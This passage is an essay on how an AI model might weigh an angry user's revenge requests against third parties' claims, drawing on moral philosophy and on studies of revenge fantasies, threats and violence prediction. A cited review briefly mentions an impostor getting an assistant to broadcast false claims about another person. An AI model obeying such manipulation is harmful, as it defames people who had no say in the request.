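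Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raises a related worry about the adviser's authority. An adviser needs some character to react to the facts at all, and absorbing so much information would change that character. The adviser might become so unlike the user that the user could reasonably ask why the adviser's opinion should count. Railton can reply that the adviser is choosing on behalf of the actual user, but the advice still depends on which of the user's traits the adviser takes as given. An adviser who accepts the user's pride as fixed will recommend something different from one who shares the user's wish to be less proud.

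These doubts have less force for small decisions that one missing fact would settle. Lonnie doesn't need to compare whole lives to see that he should drink water. Likewise, a user who learns that the email will reach the colleague's children through a shared family account may drop the idea at once, as would any sensible version of the user. The theory is weaker when the user is deciding what sort of person to be.

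### The calm avenger

Suppose the user waits three months, checks the dates, consults a lawyer and sleeps well. They come back still wanting the colleague to lose her job and her reputation in the industry. They have considered letting it go but would be ashamed to, because their father let people take advantage of him and they resolved long ago to be different.

This user is wholehearted, states the aim as a value while calm, and has followed the same policy for many years. Frankfurt accepts that such people exist. He considers the unity of a free will "purely structural", so a person can have it whatever they want. He also grants that what some people care about may require them to harm what others love, and that the two sides may have no option except to separate or "to slug it out".

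Frankfurt thinks some choices are out of bounds for any rational person. Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Frankfurt replies that anyone with that preference would be crazy, even if they had made no error of logic, because nobody else could bring themselves to choose it. Revenge on a colleague is different because most people understand it, and Frankfurt says it is natural to be angry at someone who deliberately injures something we love.

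One could instead adopt a more demanding idea of rationality. Gabriel describes a view, found in various forms in Kant, Derek Parfit and Amartya Sen, that rational people must also choose worthwhile ends. On this view, a person who neglected health and friends to count the blades of grass in a field would be irrational however well informed they were. Ruining someone over a promotion might also be irrational. Gabriel considers this view too contested and too indeterminate to be a good basis for aligning AI. It would also change the position under discussion, because an assistant that set aside every endorsed aim that isn't worthwhile would be serving its developer's idea of what is worth wanting, and the user's endorsement would have little effect on what it does.

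Without some such addition, the position has the uncomfortable result that an assistant has reason to slow down the user who is furious at one in the morning and may never send anything, but to help the user who has thought carefully about how to destroy someone. Calm reflection may usually soften people, as a defender could say, but that would be little help to a colleague targeted by someone it doesn't soften.

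### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Reflection can also go wrong when the impulse is kind. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn is helping Jim escape from slavery. Huck grew up among slave owners, and he feels guilty because he thinks he is robbing the woman who owns Jim. He decides to turn Jim in, but on his way to do it, two armed men ask about his companion and he lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he is ashamed, believing he was too weak to do the right thing.

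Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), treats this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy luckily wins. He compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who also felt some sympathy but put his principles first. Bennett thinks people should use their sympathies to check their principles, but not that they should always follow their feelings. Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). She argues that during his time with Jim, Huck comes to respond to the fact that Jim is a person like himself, though he could never state this as a reason. In her view, he deserves praise for the lie because he was moved by what made it right.

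Suppose an angry user comes from a family that repays every insult. They have decided, calmly and in line with everything they believe, to tell all their relatives about a cousin's debts. The night before, they remember that the cousin once sat with them in hospital, and they ask the assistant to write him a short, friendly note instead. "I know I'm being soft," they add. In Frankfurt's terms, this user disowns the desire to be kind and identifies with the desire for revenge. An assistant that served only the endorsed aim would steer them back to revealing the debts, which seems plainly wrong.

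Watson offers a partial reply, which is that some attitudes sound like values but come only from upbringing. A person raised to believe that divorce is wicked may still recoil from it after they stop seeing any justification for staying married. If the user's attachment to the family code is like that, they don't really value revenge. But this reply works only for people who no longer believe in the code they grew up with, and Huck still believes in his, as the user might.

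An angry impulse can also be the better one, as it was for the user who left an abusive partner. A defender of serving what users endorse on reflection could say that an assistant should slow people down only when the impulse is cruel. That rule is sensible, but the reason for it is to protect the person who would get hurt, regardless of what the user would endorse.

### Choosing a standard of good reflection

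Asking what a user would want when "calm and informed" already involves choosing which conditions to favour. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that the usual conditions for idealised preferences, such as full information, freedom from pressure and enough time to think, are themselves meta-preferences, meaning preferences about one's own preferences. Other people might prefer different conditions. Some feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and the paper cites research suggesting that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones.

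A user might say, "I always talk myself out of it by morning, and then she does it again." This person believes they judge the situation best at one in the morning, when they have stopped making excuses. An assistant that tells them to wait until noon is applying a standard of good reflection that they have considered and rejected. It may still be right about the email, but it can't claim to be deferring to the user's own view of when they think best.

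Watching what the user does won't settle the matter either. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that, without normative assumptions, an observer can't work out from someone's behaviour both what they prefer and how rational they are. If a user drafts five furious emails and sends none, an assistant can't tell from that alone whether better judgement or fear stopped them each time.

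The paper also warns against always putting meta-preferences first, since a weak one shouldn't override a strong first-order preference. For example, a user may have a slight wish to be more forgiving but strongly want credit for two years of work.

### What an assistant can act on

Reflective endorsement is most useful to an assistant when the user brings up the conflict. If an angry user says "I promised myself I'd drop this," the assistant can take the remark seriously without guessing what the user would endorse on reflection. It can repeat the remark back and ask whether the user now wants help dropping the matter or pursuing it. Clinicians similarly ask whether violent fantasies are welcome or unwelcome to the person having them.

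When the user hasn't expressed any conflict, the assistant can ask one question, such as whether they would be glad or sorry to wake up no longer wanting this. If they would be glad, it can offer to keep a draft until the morning. If they would be sorry, it should stop treating the wish as a passing mood and base any remaining objection on the facts or the harm. The assistant has to accept either answer, because if it keeps asking until the user gives the gentle one, it may create the endorsement it was meant to check for. Franklin and colleagues argue that how people come to have a preference matters as well as whether they approve of it.

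An assistant can't infer what a user would endorse on reflection from what the user hasn't said. If it guesses, it will probably substitute its developer's idea of a calm, sensible person, who may have little in common with the user. Researchers are working on better ways to find out what people endorse, but even a perfect method would reveal only the user's attitudes. If the user is angry at a colleague, that colleague's job could still depend on whether the user is kind after a good night's sleep.

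## The case for limits that no user's wish can lift

The colleague in the promotion case has claims that don't depend on what the user wants, either tonight or after months of thought. Nobody may lie about her, threaten her or hurt her just because an angry person would like it. She can waive some of those claims, as people do when they agree to a roast at their own leaving party, but nobody else can waive them for her. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, illustrate the idea with Mr A, who doesn't want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. However strong that second wish is, what Ms B reads is up to her.

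### Wishes that don't count

The economist John Harsanyi was a utilitarian who thought morality should aim to satisfy people's preferences, added up across everyone. In an essay in Sen and Williams's collection, he first replaces what people want now with what they would want if calm and informed. Before adding up these preferences, he also excludes antisocial ones, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if people would still have them when calm and informed.

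Harsanyi's reason is that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill and human sympathy. Goodwill towards the user can't oblige anyone to help the user hurt the colleague out of malice. Harsanyi says the user still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality", because the hostile part is excluded.

Suppose 200 people at the firm would enjoy reading about the colleague's humiliation. If their enjoyment counts, then with a large enough audience it could outweigh her misery. Harsanyi's exclusion of such enjoyment prevents that, though he notes that another utilitarian, J. J. C. Smart, took the opposite view.

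Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that setting aside rash or excited decisions makes Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to liberty. That objection applies to Harsanyi's first change, which an assistant doesn't need to adopt. An assistant can take a user's angry wish as it stands and still give no weight to the malice in it.

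Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), calls this kind of exclusion "laundering" preferences. He contrasts two ways to stop a nasty preference from doing damage. An output filter rules out certain options whatever the reasons for them, as legal rights usually do. An input filter leaves certain preferences out when people weigh the options.

An assistant needs both input and output filters. Suppose an employee has good evidence that a colleague faked her expenses, and wants to report it mainly out of spite. An input filter gives the spite no weight, but the complaint is still worth writing because the employer ought to know. An assistant that refused to help anyone with a malicious motive would end up protecting the fraud. Output filters are for things like lies and threats, which the assistant should refuse to write even for a user with admirable motives.

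Goodin would rather justify laundering preferences by appeal to people's own preferences than to someone else's ideals. People may base a preference on bad information, wish they didn't have it, or want something else that conflicts with it. He argues that even a sadist depends on other people's dignity, because kicking a man is more satisfying than kicking a dog only if society recognises that the man matters more. These arguments may work on a user who is torn, but not on the calm avenger, who has already thought it through and might be happy for the colleague to vanish from the industry.

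Goodin's argument from reciprocal forbearance applies even to a user who still wants revenge when calm. People give up their meddlesome wishes about others on condition that others do the same. The user therefore has reason to want assistants to refuse when a colleague, neighbour or ex asks for lies about the user. But Goodin admits that the majority will never need forbearance from some minorities, and that only moral principle explains why it tolerates rules protecting them. A manager with a grudge against a cleaner may have just as little to fear from the cleaner, so the case for protecting the cleaner needs something like Harsanyi's appeal to sympathy.

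Goodin also thinks that counting a degrading wish disrespects its target, even if nothing comes of it. This gives an assistant a reason not to say, "She deserves it, but I can't write that." The reason is weaker in a private chat than in a legislature, the setting Goodin has in mind, because the colleague will probably never see the reply.

### What an assistant is for

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) arrive at a similar limit without adding up anyone's preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what people value, not what an assistant should ultimately serve. Preferences also shift, so the rule "Do what the user prefers" often fails to identify a single action, and the action it does identify is sometimes unacceptable.

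They propose that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role. They say a good assistant respects other people, admits when it is unsure what the user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, and may put that person's values ahead of an immediate request. They note that much training already works roughly this way, since paid raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, not whether they would like it for themselves. But ordinary users who give a cruel email a thumbs-up aren't applying such a standard.

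Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an assistant might dissuade an angry person who wishes harm from acting "against their better nature", and might refuse a request to harm others directly. Such dissuasion can work only if the user has a better nature to appeal to, and the calm avenger may have none where this colleague is concerned. The assistant can still refuse, because refusal doesn't depend on the user's character.

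The word "directly" is unclear here, because a drafted email harms nobody until the user sends it. Anthropic's guidance for Claude, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, generally treats direct harm as worse than helping someone else do harm, but it also compares Claude to a contractor who won't violate safety codes that protect others. The user's choice to send the email reduces the assistant's responsibility but doesn't remove it if the assistant knowingly wrote the lies. If the assistant can post messages itself, the user may not have to do anything more. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research, mentions a case in which an impostor got an assistant to broadcast false claims about another person.

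*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that assistants should be fiduciaries, bound to act in the user's best interests as a guardian must act in a child's. If loyalty to the user were its only duty, such an assistant would protect the colleague less, because it would refuse to help with the email only when it was likely to backfire on the user. But human fiduciaries have other duties too. A lawyer may not lie to the court, even to help a client. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly want assistants to promote the user's interests only within limits that keep other people from harm, a position they compare to Mill's harm principle.

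In *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk on alignment as the fair treatment of claims, Gabriel (2025) argues that telling an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless gives too little guidance when several parties are involved. For example, it doesn't settle how to weigh the user against the colleague.

### Why refusing to harm someone else isn't paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi distinguishes between forcibly preventing people from harming themselves and refusing to help them do it, which he calls "negative paternalism". He says he has no right to stop an alcoholic from drinking, but he doesn't have to buy him another drink. He treats serious damage to innocent bystanders as a separate ground for intervening.

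An assistant that refuses to write the company-wide email because it could get the user fired is practising negative paternalism. If it refuses because the email falsely accuses the colleague, it is acting to protect her. One way to tell these reasons apart is to suppose that the email works perfectly, so the user gets the promotion, is never found out and never regrets it. Objections based on the user's good no longer apply, but lies are still circulating about the colleague.

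The assistant should therefore give its real reason for refusing, such as "I won't say she forged the report when you've told me she didn't." In saying this, it doesn't claim to know the user's interests better than the user does. If it instead says "You might regret this," the user can reply that they won't, and a user who has thought about it for three months may be right.

### How much endorsement can settle

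Whether a user endorses an aim matters a good deal for some requests and not at all for others.

| | Minor, lawful harm, such as a scathing review, a formal complaint or cutting off contact | Serious harm, such as violence, stalking or a false accusation |
|---|---|---|
| **Momentary wish** | Mention the likely cost, offer to keep the draft until morning, and write it if the user still wants it | Refuse the harmful part, and stay to talk about the grievance |
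| **Endorsed aim** | Help, and do it well | Refuse, and be more worried |

In the left-hand column, the target loses something but has no claim to keep it. A harsh, honest review may lose a restaurant some customers. A formal complaint is unpleasant for the colleague, but she gets to answer it. A man may be heartbroken when his sister stops speaking to him, but he isn't entitled to her company. The main question left is whether the user really wants to do this, so it makes sense to slow down someone who is acting on impulse and simply help someone who isn't.

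Endorsement on reflection can't make a request to harm someone else acceptable, because the person who would be hurt hasn't agreed to it. It also makes the request more dangerous. Someone who asks at one in the morning how to get into an ex's flat may have dropped the idea by breakfast, but someone who has wanted this for three months has had time to learn when the ex is out, and calm thought hasn't changed their mind. Many legal systems treat a planned killing as worse than one committed in sudden rage, partly for similar reasons. An assistant that took reflection as permission would be most useful to the most dangerous users, including some whom a developer may need to report to the police.

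Some requests are lawful but devastating. In many places a user can legally tell a devout family that their son is gay, and the family might throw him out that night. Helping with such a request would be a serious harm, even if the user endorses it when calm.

### Exposing someone who deserves it

A true complaint could also cost the colleague her job, which is a serious harm. But if she won the promotion with stolen work, she has no claim to keep it or the reputation that came with it. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes spite, envy and malice, where people accept a loss to make others worse off, from punishing someone for breaking a social norm. If the theft happened, a user who wants it known is closer to punishing a broken norm.

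Harsanyi's list is too broad here because it includes resentment. Srinivasan argues that anger at a real wrong can be apt, and an assistant that ignored every resentful wish would often side with the wrongdoer. The assistant would do better to discount only the wish that the colleague suffer, and to take seriously the demand that people know what she did.

The assistant usually can't check what the colleague did. *TrustMI* (2026), a paper on how assistants trust their users, lists requests that affect a specific person whose side the assistant hasn't heard, such as a complaint to a landlord about a neighbour or a script for confronting someone tonight. Refusing all such requests would make an assistant useless to people with genuine grievances. It can instead suggest a channel where the accused can reply. Human resources can ask the colleague for her early drafts, while 400 people reading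 an email will probably judge her without hearing her side.

Sometimes the proper channel can't be trusted, for instance because the head of human resources is the colleague's friend. A truthful email to the whole company may then be the only way to get the theft investigated, so a fixed limit shouldn't forbid it. The limit should rule out invented claims, threats, and private facts unrelated to the theft. It should still allow an accurate account of what the colleague did, even from someone who hopes it will ruin her.

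### Who draws the line

Sen and Williams conclude that when Harsanyi calls a preference antisocial, he is making a moral judgement that no formal test captures. They argue that a preference can't be antisocial merely because satisfying it disappoints someone else, since that is true of every applicant who wants a job, or merely because it opposes other people's preferences, since Harsanyi's own objection to envy does that. Harsanyi admired the philosopher Leonard Nelson's distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, but admitted that Nelson had given no clear criterion for it.

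In his 1992 paper, Harsanyi excludes all "external" preferences, meaning preferences about other people's lives, when adding up what is good for society, so nobody has to decide which of them are malicious. But the rule would suit an assistant badly, because it would ignore a user's wish for a cousin to be happy as well as a wish for the cousin to be miserable.

So someone has to make the moral judgement, and at present the companies that build assistants largely do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards or, where that is impractical, want systems to follow norms those people would agree to. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which tests written principles for AI, adopts the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a constitution must be acceptable to everyone under its authority. The colleague may never use the assistant, but its rules determine what it will write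 about her. She could accept a rule that lets people complain about her truthfully, since she may want to complain about someone herself one day. It is hard to see why she would accept a rule that lets people make things up about her if they still want to after reflection.

A weakness of hypothetical agreement is that a developer still has to guess what people would agree to, just as it would have to guess what a user would endorse on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can agree on norms far more easily than on a way of ranking every outcome. That seems right for a short list of prohibitions, such as those on lies, threats and violence, but much less so for rudeness.

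Societies also disagree about what people owe each other. In some families, cutting off an elderly father is a sad private decision, while in others it is a disgrace that leaves him without care. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) favours principles that people with different values could agree on through a fair process, and allows that different systems may need different principles in different areas of life. An assistant can reasonably follow local expectations about how blunt a review should be or how to address a father. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that disagreement matters little when a system hardly affects outsiders.

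Local approval is a poor guide when the harm is serious. Suppose a man asks an assistant to help him tell his relatives that his sister has a boyfriend, in a place where the news could get her beaten. He may fully endorse the aim, and most of his neighbours may agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that counting everyone's judgement equally can lead to injustice when most people are insensitive to a harm. They suggest giving more weight to those it would affect most, and in some cases all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. The strongest objector here is probably the sister, and the assistant should refuse.

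## How often violent thoughts and revenge wishes lead to acts

Research supports the claim that most people who have revenge fantasies never act on them. But psychiatric patients who report violent thoughts are somewhat more likely than other patients to become violent, and people convicted of threatening to kill someone often commit violence later.

An assistant that reads "I could kill her" may brush off a user who means it if it knows only that such thoughts are common, or treat an ordinary bad day as an emergency if it knows only that many killers once fantasised about killing.

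### How many people have violent thoughts

The most quoted figure comes from the psychologists Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets, who found that 68% of the undergraduates they studied had had at least one homicidal fantasy. According to Gellerman and Suddath's 2005 research review, *Violent Fantasy, Dangerousness, and the Duty to Warn and Protect*, about 30% of the men and 15% of the women had such fantasies frequently. Most of the men said theirs lasted at least a few minutes, and 18% of the men reported fantasies lasting a few hours. The longer ones tended to include strategies. Another researcher, Crabb, followed the same procedure but asked about recent fantasies, and 47% of the students reported one.

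Both studies asked students to describe recent thoughts about killing someone but did not define "fantasy", so a flash of rage in traffic could count the same as an afternoon spent working out how to do it. The lack of a definition probably accounts for some of the high figures.

Studies that ask about a shorter period or a more specific thought tend to find lower rates. The University of Cambridge describes a study that followed teenagers in Zurich into adulthood. At age 20, 14% of the men and 5.5% of the women had thought about killing someone they knew in the past month. Being harmed or humiliated by other people affected how often the teenagers had violent thoughts, but money troubles and parents' separation made no significant difference. *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation* (Fekih-Romdhane, Malaeb and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 577 adolescents in Lebanon, who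 passed the questionnaire on to people they knew. About 29% had thought at least occasionally about killing someone they knew, and 44% about using violence to get back at someone who had harmed them. Only two thought about killing an acquaintance "very often".

These surveys show that most people who imagine killing someone never do it. In most countries, far fewer than one person in a hundred ever kills anybody, so even if every killer had fantasised about it first, nearly all the people with such fantasies would still never kill. But the surveys can't show whether the fantasies make killing more likely, because they have no data on what respondents did later.

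### Tracing the 19%

*The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes* (McGaughey, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a study of students, 64% had felt a desire for revenge, 19% had acted on it and 1.6% had used physical violence. These often-repeated figures probably come from *On vengeance*, for which Crombag, Rassin and Horselenberg (2003) asked 513 young people to think of a recent incident that had made them feel vengeful. Its abstract states that a minority acted but gives no percentages.

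The review doesn't make clear whether the 19% is a share of all the students or only of those who wanted revenge. If there were 513 students in all, about 328 wanted revenge. If 19% of all 513 acted, that is about 97 people, or 30% of those who wanted to. If 19% of the 328 acted, it is about 62 people. Likewise, the number who took violent revenge is either eight (about 2.5% of those who wanted revenge) or five (1.6%). Violent revenge was rare on either reading, but with so few cases, the percentage could easily have been half or twice as high.

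Accounts of the same research also include a 19% figure that is easy to mistake for the share who acted. The Dish's *Revenge Isn't Sweet* (2014) reproduces a summary in which 19% of the students who took revenge said their vengeful feelings had completely gone, compared with 40% of those who hadn't taken it.

A Dutch study has clearer denominators and a much better sample. Elshout, Nelissen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-life revenge may not effectively deter norm violations*, questioned 1,767 people, with an average age of 52, from a panel chosen to represent the Dutch population. About a third said they had never felt vengeful. Of the 1,170 who had, 440 (37.6%) had taken revenge at least once in their lives. That is about a quarter of everyone questioned.

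Taking revenge is therefore not rare over a lifetime. People may have under-reported it, because the Dutch word for revenge, *wraak*, has strong negative connotations. In a small earlier online survey by the same researchers, 152 of 200 people (76%) recalled being the victim of someone's revenge. That is twice the share of vengeful Dutch people who admitted taking revenge, although the samples differ and one avenger can have several victims.

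A lifetime figure such as the 37.6% counts anyone who has acted at least once, so it greatly overstates the chance that any particular wish will lead to an act. Someone who has wanted revenge forty times and taken it once is counted, despite having acted on only one wish in forty. An assistant usually sees a single wish, but no study here gives the rate per wish.

### What revenge usually looks like

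Elshout and colleagues asked some of the people who had taken revenge to describe one occasion. The 139 usable answers contained 172 classifiable acts, since some people had done several things at once. The most common, at 20% of the acts, was shutting the other person out, for instance by ignoring them or ending contact. Three other kinds of act made up 13% each: reporting the person to an authority, such as a boss or a court; violence, which ranged from hitting and kicking to sexual violence; and damaging someone's reputation through gossip, disclosed secrets or false accusations. Another 6% were sabotage, which included trying to get someone fired.

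An email meant to ruin a colleague would count as reputational damage or sabotage. Those two categories together contained 32 acts, compared with 22 acts of violence, so the email the user is asking for is more typical of real revenge than the violence suggested by "I could kill her."

At most 22 of the 139 people who gave a usable description of their revenge, or 16%, described a violent act. If the same share applied to all 440 people who had taken revenge, roughly 6% of those who had ever felt vengeful would have a violent episode to describe. The true figure could be higher, because people described only one occasion each and 86 of the 225 people asked gave no usable description. Some of those 86 said it was too private, and their acts may have been the worst.

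Revenge was also slow. Only 14% acted within a minute of the offence, 65% waited at least a day, and 48% waited a week or more. People who planned more tended to wait longer. A night's sleep therefore doesn't always end a wish for revenge. But the study timed only revenge that people eventually took, so its figures leave out wishes that faded overnight and don't show that waiting is useless. An assistant that offers to keep a draft until morning may still prevent a lot of regretted emails, but it can't count on the delay to stop someone who is planning revenge.

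The severity of an offence seems to be a poor guide to who will take revenge. *Situational Precursors of Revenge*, by Elshout, Nelissen and colleagues, used the same panel to compare people who described taking revenge with people who described only wanting to. Those who took revenge hadn't suffered more severe offences, but they were more likely to have had an opportunity and to be describing an incident in which someone had excluded them. Hindsight may exaggerate the role of opportunity, since anyone who took revenge knows it was possible, while people who held back may tell themselves it wasn't. The finding is still relevant to a writing assistant, because a user who wants to humiliate a colleague but can't find the words has less opportunity than one with a finished email and a list of recipients.

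### Whether violent thoughts raise the risk

Gellerman and Suddath conclude that the research shows no consistent predictive relationship between violent fantasies and dangerous behaviour. This doesn't rule out a link. They also report that no study of people outside prison had adequately tested whether the fantasies predict violence, so much of the inconsistency comes from a lack of suitable research. The best follow-up study they cover found a weak relationship.

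That study, by Thomas Grisso and colleagues (2000), was part of the MacArthur project on mental disorder and violence in the United States. The researchers asked 1,136 psychiatric inpatients whether they ever daydreamed or thought about physically hurting someone. Patients who said yes answered questions about how recent and frequent the thoughts were, how long they had had them, what kind of injury they imagined, and whether the imagined harm was getting worse. They also said whether the thoughts were about one person or several, and how close they were to the people they imagined hurting. About 30% reported having such thoughts within the past two months.

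Within 20 weeks of leaving hospital, 26% of the patients with recent violent thoughts had been violent, compared with 16% of the others. Among patients who still reported violent thoughts after discharge, the rate was 37%. The link between violent thoughts and violence was also stronger among patients whose psychiatric symptoms had been more severe in hospital. No detail of the fantasies predicted violence better than whether a patient had them at all, though most people would expect a detailed fantasy about one particular person to be more worrying than a vague one.

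So violent thoughts did carry extra risk for these patients, though the researchers wondered whether a gap of ten percentage points was large enough to matter clinically. It is also unclear how much of the 37% reflects thoughts that came before the violence. The later reports of violent thoughts came from the same weeks as the violence, so some patients may have been describing thoughts that began after a fight.

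### How much a violent thought should change an estimate

One way to judge the size of the effect is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common violent thoughts are among people who go on to be violent than among people who don't. The published percentages are enough to calculate it.

Among 1,000 patients like those in the study, about 300 would report violent thoughts, and 26% of them, or 78, would become violent. Of the 700 who wouldn't report such thoughts, 16%, or 112, would become violent. In total, 190 of the 1,000 would become violent, so the base rate, meaning the share of all patients who become violent, is 19%.

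Of the 190 violent patients, 78 (41%) had reported violent thoughts, compared with 222 (27%) of the 810 who weren't violent. Dividing 41% by 27% gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

To use the ratio, one multiplies it by the odds of the outcome:

odds after learning of the thoughts = odds before × likelihood ratio

The patients' odds of violence were 190 to 810, or about 0.23. Multiplying these odds by 1.5 gives about 0.35, equivalent to a probability of 26%, the rate the researchers observed. The same method gives an odds ratio of about 2.5 for the patients whose thoughts persisted. The table applies both ratios to lower base rates.

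| Base rate | With recent violent thoughts (ratio 1.5) | With persistent violent thoughts (ratio 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 19%, as in the hospital study | 26% | 37% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 | 2.5 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 2.5 in 10,000 |

Nobody knows what share of people who use AI assistants go on to commit violence, and the figure depends on the period and on what counts as violence. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 users will seriously injure someone in the next few months. Learning that a user has violent thoughts would raise the estimate for that user to 1.5 in 10,000. A company that called the police about every user with such thoughts would report nearly 6,700 people for each one who went on to injure someone. To raise the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to even 10%, a sign would have to be about 1,100 times as common among users who go on to injure someone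 as among those who don't.

A lack of reported violent thoughts is also weak evidence that someone won't be violent. In the example, 112 of the 190 violent patients, or 59%, hadn't reported any violent thoughts, so a system that looked only for such reports would have missed them. These patients may have hidden their thoughts, or hit someone in an argument that neither person expected.

### Other groups and other kinds of thought

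Brucato and colleagues followed 200 young people whom clinicians considered at high risk of psychosis. Fekih-Romdhane and colleagues note that 32.5% of the group reported violent thoughts, about the same share as in the hospital study. These thoughts strongly predicted both violent behaviour and a first episode of psychosis. This result is more worrying than the hospital study's, but only 65 people had violent thoughts, and all were already under clinical care for symptoms that most angry users don't have.

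Among the Lebanese adolescents, violent thoughts and physical aggression had a correlation of 0.59, which is high for a psychological survey. But the adolescents answered both sets of questions at the same time, so the result can't show which came first. The aggression questions also asked about threatening people as well as hitting them, so the correlation is not with violent acts alone.

Violent fantasies may result from fights as well as lead to them. Kenrick and Sheets found that students who fantasised more about killing also reported more physical conflicts, but couldn't say whether the fantasies led to the conflicts. *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* cites evidence that being bullied leads to more violent thoughts later. If a user keeps imagining hurting someone, that person may therefore be repeatedly hurting the user. An assistant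 that considers only whether the user might hurt someone could fail to notice that the user is in danger.

*The role of self-regulatory control processes in understanding aggressive ideations and behaviors*, which questioned people repeatedly as they went about their days, found that aggressive thoughts tended to come before verbal aggression. Shouting at someone is much more common than assaulting them, and it is closer to what an angry user might do with a drafted message. Aggressive thoughts may be a useful warning of verbal aggression, even though they do little to predict who will commit a serious assault.

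How people respond to their anger may matter more than how angry they are. Contreras (2021), in *Anger Rumination vs. Revenge Planning*, found that people who planned revenge reported more aggression, but brooding on anger without thoughts of revenge was not linked to aggression. This is a master's thesis based on self-reports, so it is only weak evidence that planning deserves more attention than anger.

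Some violent thoughts horrify the people who have them. A gentle person with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, may be tormented by unwanted images of stabbing a relative. Clinicians generally assume that such thoughts have very different implications from the aggressive "scripts" of people with a history of violence. Fernandez, Daffern and colleagues (2022) call that assumption premature in *Exploring predictors of aggressive intrusive thoughts and aggressive scripts*, because researchers have usually studied the two kinds of thought separately, in different groups of people. Until researchers have tested the assumption properly, an assistant shouldn't tell a frightened user that such thoughts are always harmless, and it has even less reason to say that the user is dangerous.

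### When someone has made a threat

Evidence that violent fantasies are mostly harmless doesn't show that threats are harmless too, because a threat states an intention. *Threats to kill* (Warren, Mullen and colleagues, 2008) traced 613 people convicted of threatening to kill in the Australian state of Victoria. Within ten years, 44% had been convicted of a further violent offence, and 19 people (3%) had killed someone.

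Only 3% of the group were convicted of homicide, but that is far higher than the rate in the general population over a decade. These results show that some people who threaten to kill go on to do so. More than half of the group, however, had no further conviction for violence.

Both numbers describe people convicted of making threats, which means that somebody took the threat seriously enough to call the police, and a court agreed. The sample leaves out threats that everyone laughed off, and the people in it may well have been more violent than average before they threatened anyone. The 44% also covers violence against anybody, not only the person threatened. The study doesn't show how often saying "I'm going to kill him" to a friend over a drink is followed by an attack. It also can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio without knowing how often people who never became violent had made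 similar threats.

People also make threats to influence the person they threaten. A man who tells his ex that he will kill her may want to frighten her into coming back, and he can do that without touching her. Someone who says the same thing only to an AI assistant mostly lacks that motive, because the ex will never hear it. The user may be venting or joking, but if not, they may be telling the assistant what they intend to do.

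### Why fantasies turn up whenever researchers start from attackers

Violent fantasies look like a much stronger warning sign in research on murderers than in follow-up studies. Gellerman and Suddath describe FBI studies of 36 men who had committed sexual murders. More than 80% of the men reported daydreaming in childhood, adolescence and adulthood, and 61% said they had had rape fantasies when young. In another study, 13 of 16 patients convicted of sexual offences or crimes with a sexual element said they had rehearsed their crimes in fantasy.

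Such studies measure how many attackers had fantasies, but a therapist or an assistant needs to know how many people with fantasies will attack. The two proportions can differ greatly. If a population of one million includes 100 people who will carry out an attack, and 80 of them have imagined killing someone, those 80 may be a tiny share of all the people who have imagined it. If 68% of everybody else has too, as in Kenrick and Sheets's student sample, about 680,000 people share the supposed warning sign, and roughly one in 8,500 of them will attack. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 68%, or about 1.2, which is lower than in the hospital study.

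The link between fantasies and crimes often looks weaker when offenders are compared with other people. Gellerman and Suddath report that Langevin and colleagues asked sex offenders and other men about deviant sexual fantasies involving women, such as peeping or rape. Between 40% and 82% of the men in the offender groups had such fantasies, as did 64% to 77% of those in the control groups. Offenders differed more clearly in their fantasies about children, so some kinds of fantasy may be more informative to investigators than others. Even so, no single measure of fantasy was enough to sort the men into the right groups.

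The way researchers choose and question attackers can raise the figures further. After a killing, investigators search the killer's diaries and ask what he thought about in the years before, but nobody does the same with his neighbours. The killer may also give more importance to his old fantasies in hindsight, because they help explain what he did.

In *Psychological mechanisms of revenge and revenge ideations in family homicide*, Grobbink, Huijbregts and colleagues (2025) examined Dutch forensic reports on 30 cases in which someone had killed, or tried to kill, a partner or child. They classified ten cases as revenge and ten as something else, and set aside ten that they couldn't place. Because they defined revenge as behaviour that follows vengeful fantasies, thoughts and feelings, every revenge case was bound to contain some of these, so the study isn't evidence that revenge fantasies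 lead to murder. It was designed to compare the personalities and circumstances of the two groups, and it can be used for that. For example, it found no psychotic symptoms in the revenge cases, and many of the perpetrators in those cases had felt abandoned or humiliated.

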